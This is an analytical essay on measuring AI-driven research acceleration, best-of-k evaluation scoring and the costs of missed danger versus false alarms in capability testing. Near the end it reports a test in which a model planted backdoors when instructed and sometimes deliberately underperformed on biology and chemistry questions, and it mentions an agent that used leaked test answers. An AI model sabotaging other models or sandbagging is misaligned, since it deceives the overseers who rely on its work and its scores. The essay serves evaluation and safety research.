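Counting code avoids relying on people's opinions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa tried to work out how much faster research must have become if the figure is right. He treats research output as a product of two kinds of work, coding and everything else. Let M be the factor by which code output has grown, and β the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If nothing else has become faster, the simplest standard model from economics gives

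researcher uplift U = M^β

If M is 8 and β is one half, U is about 2.8. Kwa calls U serial researcher uplift. A value of 2.8 means that AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything 2.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, which is more than the ten-week example allows, although half the work was coding there too. The researcher in that example does the same project in less time, and her code output can at most double because every project still needs five weeks of other work. Anthropic's staff therefore can't simply have been doing their old projects faster. They must have changed what they do, for instance by running larger sets of experiments that need more code for each idea.

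How much this helps depends on how well extra code can replace other work. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low if the two kinds of work are like left and right shoes and high if they are like butter and margarine. Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time as productively as possible, then for any σ other than 1,

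U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows σ or g, but M is public, and once M is fixed the uplift hardly varies.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers won't want much more of it, so an eightfold increase means that coding must have become extremely fast, which frees time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up can produce the same increase. The two effects almost cancel when M is close to 7.4, so the agreement in the last column is partly luck.

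The assumption that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one is weaker. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. When Kwa allowed for this, his estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (range 1.2 to 2.6) on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the increase in code by 1.83 reduces it to about 4.4 times, which gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

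Kwa doubts that longer code explains more than about half of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. He sees no sign that the newer models write much longer code. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5.

Kwa's colleague Rush gives more weight to the weaknesses. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to 8. The simple formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also objects to drawing such a large conclusion from a single metric. Kwa describes the conclusion as his own opinion and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

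Kwa's estimate still fits METR's quite well. Greenblatt's formula converts an uplift of 2.5 into a research speed of about 1.7, which matches the part of METR's 1.9 that AI would account for. The comparison is rough, because Kwa's figure is for the spring, METR's is an average over a year, and both depend on guesses. But it does suggest that code output can increase eightfold while progress only doubles. The estimate also fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

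### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research AI has automated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Forecasters have extrapolated the trend, and thezvi quotes one projection that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027.

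The rise is so steep that it probably reflects a real change, but the level is hard to interpret. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the ratings may overstate or understate how much a colleague's instructions contributed to a result. The boundary between leading and assisting is also vague. For example, an engineer who rejects three of an agent's plans and accepts the fourth has shaped the outcome without writing any of it.

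The share of work that AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose the 26 per cent is a share of the time people used to spend, and Claude now does that work instantly while everything else takes as long as before. The company would then work 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If METR's estimate is roughly right, much of the acceleration must come from the other 74 per cent, where AI only assists, so a company that tracked only this index would miss most of the effect.

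### Whether internal use is the right baseline

The argument for relying on internal use is that it already includes everything testers struggle to reproduce. Results in 2026 gave this argument some support. Agents working alone on the NanoGPT speedrun had almost no effect on the record, and reviewers rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Good tests of agents working alone could not have corrected these expectations, because most of the gain came from people working with AI.

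For the same reason, internal use is a poor measure of any one model. Between June and October, Anthropic's staff got new models, but they also had four more months to learn how to use them, and the company may have bought processors or hired skilled engineers. The pace of research reflects all of this. A forecaster who only wants to know how fast Anthropic is moving needn't separate the causes, but a safety team deciding what to do about Model 4 does, since the model might be dangerous if another company used it better or if someone stole it.

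Internal evidence also arrives late. A model's benchmark score reflects the work that went into building it, including the help of earlier models, but does not show how much the new model will speed up the next one. Model 4 finished training in September or October 2026, so its score mainly reflects what people and older models did over the preceding months. Distinguishing a steeper trend from one unusually good result then takes several more models. Anthropic first saw the trend steepen with Mythos Preview in April and attributed this to advances by human researchers. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI half a year later.

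A generous test can be run before staff start using the model, when the company can still add safeguards or restrict access. If the company waits for proof from internal use, the model will already have done the work that the safeguards were meant to cover. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

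Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. METR's only remedy was to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement much more than is ideal. Even those who saw everything found that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

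Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement on the redactions by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR studies.

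His argument is reasonable for details of training methods but much weaker for summary figures, such as the range of staff estimates by team or the growth in spending on agents. Access did make a difference. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

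A company could produce better evidence without revealing its methods. It could give each new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month before the others. An outside evaluator could then compare how much the two halves achieve. This would separate the model's effect from the effects of hiring, processors and growing experience, and give a result within weeks. Staff on the later teams would probably resent the delay, as METR's developers resented working without AI. The company would also have to decide how to compare one team's research with another's, and a month is too short to show whether an idea improves the next large model.

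## Best of several attempts or a single run

A company that can run thousands of agents can give many of them the same task and keep the best result. Testers can do the same, and the resulting best-of-k score may be several times the model's single-run score.

### Four scores from the same runs

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its single-run score is p. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

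pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k succeed is

pass^k = p^k

If each independent attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success (p), the chance of at least one success in eight attempts (pass@8) is 57 per cent, while the chance that all eight succeed is one in 100 million. For continuous scores, such as minutes saved, a tester can instead report the expected best score, the average of the highest of k scores.

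*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request properly every time. The two measures can differ widely for the same model. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), models attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9 per cent of the tasks but every time on only 17.6 per cent. Claude Opus 5, the most dependable model, succeeded every time on 47.5 per cent.

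A tester does not know p and has to estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. Putting the observed success rate into the formula for pass@k seems natural, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this consistently gives too low a figure. The curve of pass@k flattens as p rises, so guessing p too low reduces the result by more than guessing it equally far too high increases it. The standard method is to make n runs, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and calculate

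pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction in the first line is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. The same idea works for the expected best score. If x₁ to xₙ are the scores in order from lowest to highest, the estimate is

Σ xᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), for i from k to n

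in which each score counts in proportion to how often it would be the best of a random group of k.

These estimates are right on average, but a single one can be far off. With n = 16 runs and k = 8, one success gives a pass@8 of 50 per cent, two give 77 per cent and three give 90 per cent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) therefore requires n to be reasonably large relative to k, and each run to be an independent draw. Runs are not independent when agents read notes from earlier attempts.

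Testers also have to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose a model's average success rate is 10 per cent. If it succeeds one time in ten on every task, eight attempts raise its score to 57 per cent, but if it always succeeds on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, its score stays at 10 per cent.

### What an imperfect selector does to the result

Pass@k assumes a selector that always finds a correct answer if one is among the attempts. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between pass@k and the success rate with a team's actual selector.

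Suppose the selector accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If p is 10 per cent, each attempt has a 9 per cent chance of being right and accepted, and the same chance of being wrong and accepted. The chance that the selector accepts at least one of eight attempts is 1 − 0.82⁸, or about 80 per cent. Half of the accepted answers are wrong, so the team adopts a right answer about 40 per cent of the time and a wrong answer that it believes to be right about 40 per cent of the time.

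In general, let a be the share of right answers the selector accepts and b the share of wrong ones. It accepts an attempt with probability A = pa + (1 − p)b, and the chance of ending with a right answer is

(pa / A) × (1 − (1 − A)^k)

| Attempts | Perfect selector | Accepts 90% of right, 1% of wrong | Accepts 90% of right, 10% of wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 8 | 57% | 51% | 40% |
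| Unlimited | 100% | 91% | 50% |

The last row is the selector's precision, pa/A, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that success levels off at this value however many attempts a team makes, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues that the same ceiling applies in any field where the selector sometimes accepts wrong answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found this pattern experimentally. With enough samples, almost every problem had a right answer among them, but majority voting and a trained scoring model both stopped improving before 100 samples.

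Precision also falls as tasks get harder. If the model succeeds only one time in a hundred, the selector that accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers has a precision of about 8 per cent. Extra attempts are therefore least useful to a team with a mediocre selector on tasks at the edge of the model's ability, the tasks safety testers care about most. The formula is also somewhat optimistic because it treats the selector's mistakes as independent. If a model keeps making an error the selector can't detect, more attempts produce more copies of that error.

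A team can do much better by adding a person. Suppose an engineer reads the attempts the selector accepts and never makes a mistake. She finds a right answer whenever the selector has accepted at least one, which happens 1 − 0.91⁸, or 53 per cent, of the time. This gives the team most of the benefit of a perfect selector, and she reads an average of only 1.4 attempts out of eight.

### Luck in the best score

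Noise can mislead a selector even if it has an exact scorer. Suppose eight agents each submit a training script, and all eight scripts are equally fast. Each timing has a small, normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the fastest timing will be 1.4σ shorter than the true run time.

| Runs | Average lead of the best score over the truth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6σ |
| 4 | 1.0σ |
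| 8 | 1.4σ |
| 16 | 1.8σ |
| 40 | 2.2σ |

If the script takes 100 minutes and timings vary with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the best of eight runs will seem to save almost 3 minutes, and the best of 40 will seem to save more than 4, even though nobody has made the script faster.

Usually the scripts do differ. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true speeds, again with a normal distribution. Of the winner's apparent lead over the average, the share that is real is then on average

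τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When real differences and noise are equally large, half the lead is real.

The remedy is to run the winner again and report only the new timings. The tester did not select these for being good, so they have no upward bias. Averaging four new timings reduces the standard deviation of the error to σ/2, and the tester needs only one such set, however many attempts the winner beat. When METR ran a check of this kind in the NanoGPT study, the apparent gains of two models disappeared. If the tester re-runs the top three attempts and again picks the best, a smaller bias of the same kind returns, and the final choice needs another set of timings.

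Running the winner again on the same test cases does not reveal whether it suits only those cases. That takes new ones.

### RE-Bench: short runs added together

METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, shows how much a comparison between agents and people can depend on how evaluators count attempts. Each of its seven environments has a different machine-learning problem. According to *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), participants try to reduce either a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, or a program's running time. One environment involves speeding up a script that trains language models, and another predicting a large experiment's outcome from small ones.

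For the human comparison, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) explains that the experts came from staff members' professional networks, applicants for research jobs at METR, and graduate programmes. They worked on nearly the same machines as the agents and could use AI tools. METR asked them to get a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight, and acknowledges that these two aims may have conflicted.

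METR divided each agent's total time budget into short independent runs, which lasted 30 minutes in the DeepSeek-V3 evaluation. The score for one hour was the better of two runs, the score for two hours was the best of four, and so on. METR extended the human results in a similar way, counting the better of two experts' attempts as 16 hours of work and the best of four as 32.

On this basis, the top AI systems scored four times as high as the experts with a two-hour budget, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems with 32 hours, according to Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University.

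Both scores combine separate attempts rather than measuring one worker's continuous effort. The agents' two-hour score came from several fresh starts, with a scorer to pick the best, whereas a person with two hours makes one attempt and spends part of it understanding the problem. The 32-hour human score came from four people who could not build on one another's work. That probably understates what one expert could do in 32 hours, although four experts are also more likely to include someone unusually well suited to the task.

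METR left the experiment-prediction task out of its DeepSeek-V3 tests because models often did well on it by happening to choose good numbers, and METR thought that best-of-k gave them an unfair advantage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) later found that the model's improvement over its predecessors was especially clear on this task and one other, though its total score was still well below the company's alert threshold. An improvement on the prediction task is better evidence of skill if it comes from single runs than from the best of several attempts.

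The time budget mattered as much as the choice of model. DeepSeek-V3 needed 16 hours, or 32 attempts, to match what OpenAI's o1 achieved in one hour.

METR later began using RE-Bench to measure time horizons, scoring each single run as a pass or a failure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sets the pass mark at the average score of experts who spent seven to nine hours on the task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives success rates from METR's published logs.

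| Model | Single runs that passed |
|---|---|
| o1 | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These rates are not comparable with the 2024 scores, but they give context for the four-to-one lead. Models of that generation reached an expert's typical eight-hour result in fewer than one run in ten. By the time of Opus 4.6, a single run nearly always passed, so the choice between one attempt and several hardly mattered on these tasks.

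### MLE-bench: one attempt and eight

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) directly measured the effect of extra attempts, using 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. An agent gets 24 hours and one graphics processor for each competition, and its score is the share of attempts that would have won a medal. In a large competition, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10 per cent.

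The best agent in 2024 was o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold built for such competitions. It won a medal in 16.9 per cent of competitions when given one attempt at each, and in 34.1 per cent when given eight. GPT-4o's rate rose from 8.7 per cent with one attempt to 17.0 per cent with six, about the same as o1-preview's rate with one.

If o1-preview had had the same chance of success in every competition, eight attempts would have raised its score to 77 per cent. The actual gain was much smaller, which means that its successes were concentrated in competitions that suited it, while in many others it failed every time.

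Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o one long attempt of 100 hours, which raised its score only to 11.8 per cent. Six separate attempts, totalling 144 hours, seem to have been a better use of the time, but the comparison favours them because the hidden grader picked the best of the six. In the 100-hour attempt, AIDE had to choose its own best solution, and it sometimes replaced a medal-winning one with something worse.

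Later agents do far better on single-run scores. OpenAI asks entrants to its *MLE-bench* leaderboard for the average of at least three runs. In April 2026 the highest entry scored 77.8 per cent, but its developers had disclosed that their agent used leaked test answers. In one affected competition, about online requests for free pizza, a data field with the giver's name reveals which requests succeeded. The best entries not flagged for using leaked answers scored 61.3 per cent. *Pro² Agent* (2026) has since reported medals in 57 of the 75 competitions (76 per cent), with 48 hours for each.

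Extra attempts may now add very little. *Pro² Agent* lists an average medal rate of 70.2 per cent for another system, ScienceFlow. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that at least one of the system's three runs won a medal in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72 per cent. So it won a medal on nearly every run in those 54 competitions and on none in the other 21. This comparison uses three attempts rather than eight, but in 2024 successes were much less consistent from run to run.

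Part of the reason may be that one run can now include many attempts. Even AIDE could try up to 500 solutions in a run before submitting one, so a "single" attempt already included a search in which the agent chose among its own solutions. A tester who reports one run should therefore also report how much searching the agent did within it.

Medals are a noisy measure of an agent's performance. *MLE-World* (2026) notes that 150 teams share a perfect score in a competition to recognise cacti in photographs, so an agent that scores 0.99996 gets no medal. In its comparison of methods on 17 competitions, with three runs each, one lucky run changed a method's gold medal rate by 2 percentage points. One method won twice as many golds as another but ranked lower on average on the leaderboards.

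### How much of the gain a real selector keeps

Chan and colleagues used the hidden grader to choose among attempts, which no research team can do. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested a selection method that a team could use. Its 26 engineering tasks include training small language models and writing fast code for graphics processors. Agents work for 4 to 18 hours with access to some of the test cases, and their final score is based on hidden ones. Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task.

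| Model | Average attempt | Best of eight, chosen by the hidden grader | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | 68.3% | $105 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | 58.3% | $235 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | 57.1% | $52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.4% | 23.4% | $1.37 |

Cole and colleagues then picked the attempt with the best score on the visible cases and looked up its hidden score. On the 21 tasks where they could do this, the chosen attempt beat a random one by 6.4 points on average, about half the gain from picking the attempt with the best hidden score. This share was 71 per cent on machine-learning tasks but only 34 per cent on software tasks, where one attempt in seven passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden cases. In a task on detecting faulty bearings, every attempt got full marks on the visible data, so those scores gave no basis for choosing between attempts.

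The visible scores ranked attempts fairly well but overstated their performance. The submissions scored 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. A company that picks its best attempt by visible score should keep some fresh cases back for a final measurement.

Cole and colleagues also tested whether a fixed amount of time is better spent on one long run or on two runs of half the length. On five tasks, the long run beat the short run with the higher visible score by 5.7 points, and it beat the better short run chosen in hindsight by 3.4 points. On the model-training task, the long run beat the short run with the higher visible score by 13 points.

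The most generous way to spend a test budget depends on how well the agent uses long runs. In 2024, METR split its budget into half-hour runs because agents of the time made little use of longer ones. A tester who did the same with the models in OWE-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, would probably get a lower score than from one uninterrupted run.

### What a company would pay

The simplest measure of cost is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) requires the total to include failed attempts, error recovery and review. If an attempt costs $300 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $3,000, excluding review.

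The number of attempts worth buying depends on how much a success is worth. With a perfect selector, attempt number k helps only if all earlier ones have failed, so it raises the chance of success by p(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 10% and a success is worth $10,000 to the company, the first attempt is worth $1,000, the twelfth $314 and the thirteenth $282. If each attempt costs $300 and the company launches them all at once, it should buy 12.

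If the company can wait for each result, it should buy one attempt at a time and stop at the first success. Each new attempt has the same 10 per cent chance of success and is worth $1,000, so it makes sense to continue as long as the company still believes the 10 per cent estimate. Twenty failures in a row would be a good reason to doubt that estimate.

With the selector that accepts a tenth of wrong answers, the company must also count the cost of mistakes. Eight attempts cost $2,400 and give a 40 per cent chance of a right answer, worth $4,000 on average, and a 40 per cent chance of adopting a wrong one. The company loses money on average if a wrong answer costs it more than about $4,000. A faulty change to a small script might waste only an afternoon, but one in a large training run could waste many times $4,000. In that case it would be worth hiring the engineer to check the accepted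 attempts, because she removes the wrong answers and raises the chance of a right one to 53 per cent.

Money for more attempts could also be spent on a better model. In OWE-Bench, eight attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol cost $417 and reach 57.1 per cent if the hidden grader picks the best one. With a realistic selector that keeps half the gain over a single attempt, they would reach about 49 per cent. One attempt by Claude Fable 5.2 costs $105 and averages 54.6 per cent. These prices exclude the processors the agents use for experiments, and including them would make the eight attempts compare even less favourably.

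### Where best-of-k is a fair score

Researchers make many attempts and publish the ones that work, so it is reasonable to allow an agent several tries. The best score fairly measures how useful the agent would be in practice when the company could make and afford the same number of attempts and recognise the best one. How far these conditions hold depends on the kind of research.

| Work | How a team finds the best attempt | Suitable score |
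|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code for graphics processors | Compares outputs and times the code, in seconds | Best of many, with new timings and new inputs for the winner |
| Tuning a small model | Trains it again, in minutes or hours | Best of as many as the processor budget allows, after re-running the winner |
| Changing how a large model is trained | Needs a large and costly training run | Single run, or best of the few that a company would pay for |
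| Interpreting results, or choosing what to study | Expert judgement, often months later | Single run |
| Writing code that later experiments depend on, without review | Nobody notices the error | Chance that every step is right |

Best-of-k is most misleading for the case in the last row. Suppose an agent carries out a 20-step project, including preparing data and writing an evaluation program, and nobody checks the work between steps. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are right only 36 per cent of the time. The agent could have a pass@8 close to 100 per cent on each step and still produce a wrong result in most projects.

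Some testers would keep the hidden grader even for work that nobody can easily check today, because pass@k is an upper limit on what any selector could get from the same k attempts. It remains valid if the company builds a better selector next year. This reason is sound when the tester wants to bound the model's ability, but the limit holds only for that number of attempts and that length of run. A company can make 800 attempts where the tester made eight, or let one agent work for a month.

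## The costs of missing danger and of false alarms

A better scaffold, an exact scorer or more attempts make a test more likely to catch a dangerous model, but also more likely to flag a harmless one. How generous a test should be depends on which mistake does more harm.

Suppose a company has to decide whether to apply stronger safeguards to a new model. Let P be the probability that the model is dangerous and C the cost of applying the safeguards to a harmless model (a false alarm). Let L be the harm that the safeguards would have prevented if the model is dangerous (a missed danger). If the company acts, it wastes C with probability 1 − P. If it does nothing, it loses L with probability P. Acting is cheaper on average when P × L is greater than (1 − P) × C, which is the same as

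P > C / (C + L)

If missing a danger and raising a false alarm are equally harmful, the company should act once danger is more likely than not. If missing a danger is nine times as harmful, it should act once the probability of danger exceeds 10 per cent. Kaur expresses this rule in odds.

### An illustrative comparison

In this invented example, a company tests 1,000 new models, of which 100 are dangerous, so the prior probability of danger is 10 per cent. A generous test catches 95 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 40 per cent of the safe ones. A realistic test catches 70 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent.

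| | Generous test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 5 | 30 |
| Safe models flagged | 360 | 90 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 21% | 44% |
| Chance that a passed model is dangerous | 0.9% | 3.6% |

The generous test catches 25 more dangerous models and raises 270 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if missing a dangerous model is more than 10.8 times (270/25) as harmful as a false alarm.

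In general, if p is the prior probability of danger, the break-even ratio is

L / C = (extra false-alarm rate / extra catch rate) × (1 − p) / p

With a prior of 2 per cent, the same two tests break even when missing a danger is about 59 times as bad as a false alarm. With a prior of 30 per cent, they break even at 2.8 times. Generous test conditions are therefore worth more as models approach the threshold.

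At some ratios of L to C, the company should do the same thing whatever the test finds. If L is less than about 1.3 times C, even a flag from the realistic test doesn't justify safeguards. If L is more than 27 times C, a pass on the realistic test doesn't justify leaving safeguards out, so a company that puts L at 50 times C gains nothing by running that test alone. The generous test remains useful until L reaches 108 times C.

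### Why a missed danger could be so costly

Analysts can at least roughly estimate L for cyberattacks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the expected number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm a successful attack does, then compare the totals with and without AI. They anchor the calculation to an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion in damage a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. When they applied the method to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to produce a usable number.

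They didn't model harm from automated AI research, because it has no single path to harm and could instead worsen other dangers, such as the concentration of power or the loss of control over AI systems. They proposed a threshold based on the rate of AI progress. The belief that L is large for research ability therefore rests more on argument than on data.

Safeguards can fall behind when a company is late to notice that its progress has accelerated. If the acceleration is by a factor of 1.9, as METR estimated for Anthropic, and the company notices six months late, it has made more than 11 months of progress at the old rate, while the people who design its safeguards have had only six months.

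The effects of discovering a dangerous capability late are also hard to undo. A company can withdraw the model, but its staff can't unlearn the training methods the model helped them find, and the company would have to give up any stronger models it had already built with those methods. If someone has stolen the weights, the company can't even withdraw the original model.

Most of the use may also be invisible to outsiders. Customers and independent researchers often find faults in public products, but they can't examine an AI system that only the company's staff use. Delaying the public release doesn't help much either. In Anterola and colleagues' cyber model, checks on who may use an AI system reduce the expected harm, but a company's researchers have full access before any customer does.

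These arguments show that L could be very large, but L is an average, and many missed dangers may cause no harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose a false alarm costs $50 million. If every missed danger caused $1 billion of harm, the ratio would be 20 and the company in the example should prefer the generous test. If only one in ten did and the rest caused none, L would be $100 million, the ratio would be 2, and the realistic test would be better. Frequent retesting also lowers L, because the company discovers its mistake sooner.

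### What a false alarm costs

The most obvious effect of a false alarm is delay, because safeguards take time to build and customers may have to wait for the product. If the safeguards restrict what staff can do with the model, they also slow down safety researchers, who may use the same model to write code, run experiments and look for faults in other systems.

False alarms also reduce trust in later warnings. In the example, about four in five of the generous test's alarms are false. If, after several false alarms, managers act on only 60 per cent of the test's alarms, the company responds to 57 per cent of dangerous models (0.95 × 0.6), fewer than if it acted on every alarm from the realistic test. The generous test also still raises more false alarms, so it is now worse than the realistic test in both respects.

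Managers may instead raise the threshold, which is an easy way to save money when a test keeps triggering expensive safeguards for models that seem harmless. Other companies may then do the same because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, they face pressure to match a competitor with weaker or less verifiable triggers. Anterola and colleagues also report that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy left its cyber threshold undecided and that version 3.0 dropped the category. But there is no evidence that false alarms were the reason, and a company can also loosen its thresholds because a test has correctly found danger.

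If a company announces that its model can do a research engineer's job, competitors may also decide that the goal is within reach and spend more on it. If the alarm was false, the race speeds up without any danger having been avoided. The company can limit this effect by telling a regulator before it tells the public, though outsiders would then have less to check.

The company bears most of C, but most of L would fall on other people. Suppose the true ratio of L to C is 30, and the company would bear all of C but only a tenth of L. Its own ratio is then 3, so it would choose the realistic test even though the generous one is better overall. A company's reluctance to test generously is therefore weak evidence that generous testing isn't worthwhile. Fines and legal liability can bring the company's ratio closer to the true one.

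### When overestimating is the more dangerous mistake

So far, the calculation counts an overestimate only as wasted money. An overestimate becomes dangerous if the company uses the same score to decide which work the model can do. A company that believes its model is as good as a research engineer may let it check training code for hidden flaws, or judge whether the next model is safe.

Suppose a test gives an agent eight attempts to find a planted flaw, and at least one attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A single attempt then succeeds only 25 per cent of the time. If a company mistakes the 90 per cent for the success rate of a single attempt and runs the agent once on each piece of code, it will miss three flaws in four. It could run the agent eight times and have a person check every alarm, but people would then still be doing part of the safety work.

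If a company is deciding whether to trust a model with safety work, underestimating the model wastes some staff time, but overestimating it leaves a fault that nobody is looking for. The company therefore needs the single-run score, preferably measured on safety work. The generous score is appropriate for deciding whether the model needs guarding.

The system must also be willing to do the work honestly, as well as skilled enough to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports tests of a near-final version of the model by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo told the model to sabotage another model through fine-tuning, for example by planting a backdoor. Counting the best of ten attempts, it scored 0.88 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.66 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It rarely deceived its users, but it sometimes deliberately underperformed on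 questions about biology or chemistry.

The sabotage tasks were short, and Apollo didn't test whether the model could hide its work from realistic monitoring. The results aren't evidence that the model would sabotage a safety project, but a company that gives such a project to a model with these skills has to check more than whether the work looks competent.

### Three precautionary decisions

Companies have already acted on dangers they could not confirm. The following decisions were not about research ability, but they give some idea of the downsides of a possible false alarm.

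In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are meant to prevent weapons misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed them, but its policy required them unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The policy also allowed the company to apply a stricter standard without being sure it was necessary.

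Anthropic put more than 100 security controls in place, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. It also added classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It said the classifiers required moderate extra computation and might sometimes affect legitimate questions. Anthropic might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

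*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. A commenter wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its promise by treating Opus 4 as if it needed the protections, without deciding that it did. A precautionary decision can therefore leave outsiders unsure which obligations apply.

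OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe biological harm, which is how it defines "High" capability. The agent did no better than the earlier o3 model on several tests. But OpenAI reasoned that each recent model had brought a small improvement, and that together these could cross the threshold.

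The agent's monitors involve the same trade-off between missed danger and false alarms. On a test set that OpenAI built from hard cases, the monitor that judged whether answers were dangerous caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous ones, and about 35 per cent of the answers it flagged were safe. The error rate would be different for ordinary users. OpenAI deliberately favoured catching danger and accepted that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses.

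The decision also won OpenAI some credibility. *Risky Business*, by the non-profit NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the classification as a model for other developers. OpenAI treated later models the same way, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, so the burden of a false alarm can recur with every release.

It is hard to know whether the 2025 decisions were false alarms, because effective safeguards prevent the harm that would have proved them right. Later experiments offer some evidence. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, mentions a 153-person trial using mid-2025 models, in which AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage laboratory procedure. In another study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible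 protocol for recovering a virus than people with only the internet. These results suggest that the models helped more with planning than with laboratory work. The danger may therefore have been smaller than the companies feared, but it was reasonable to worry about it at the time.

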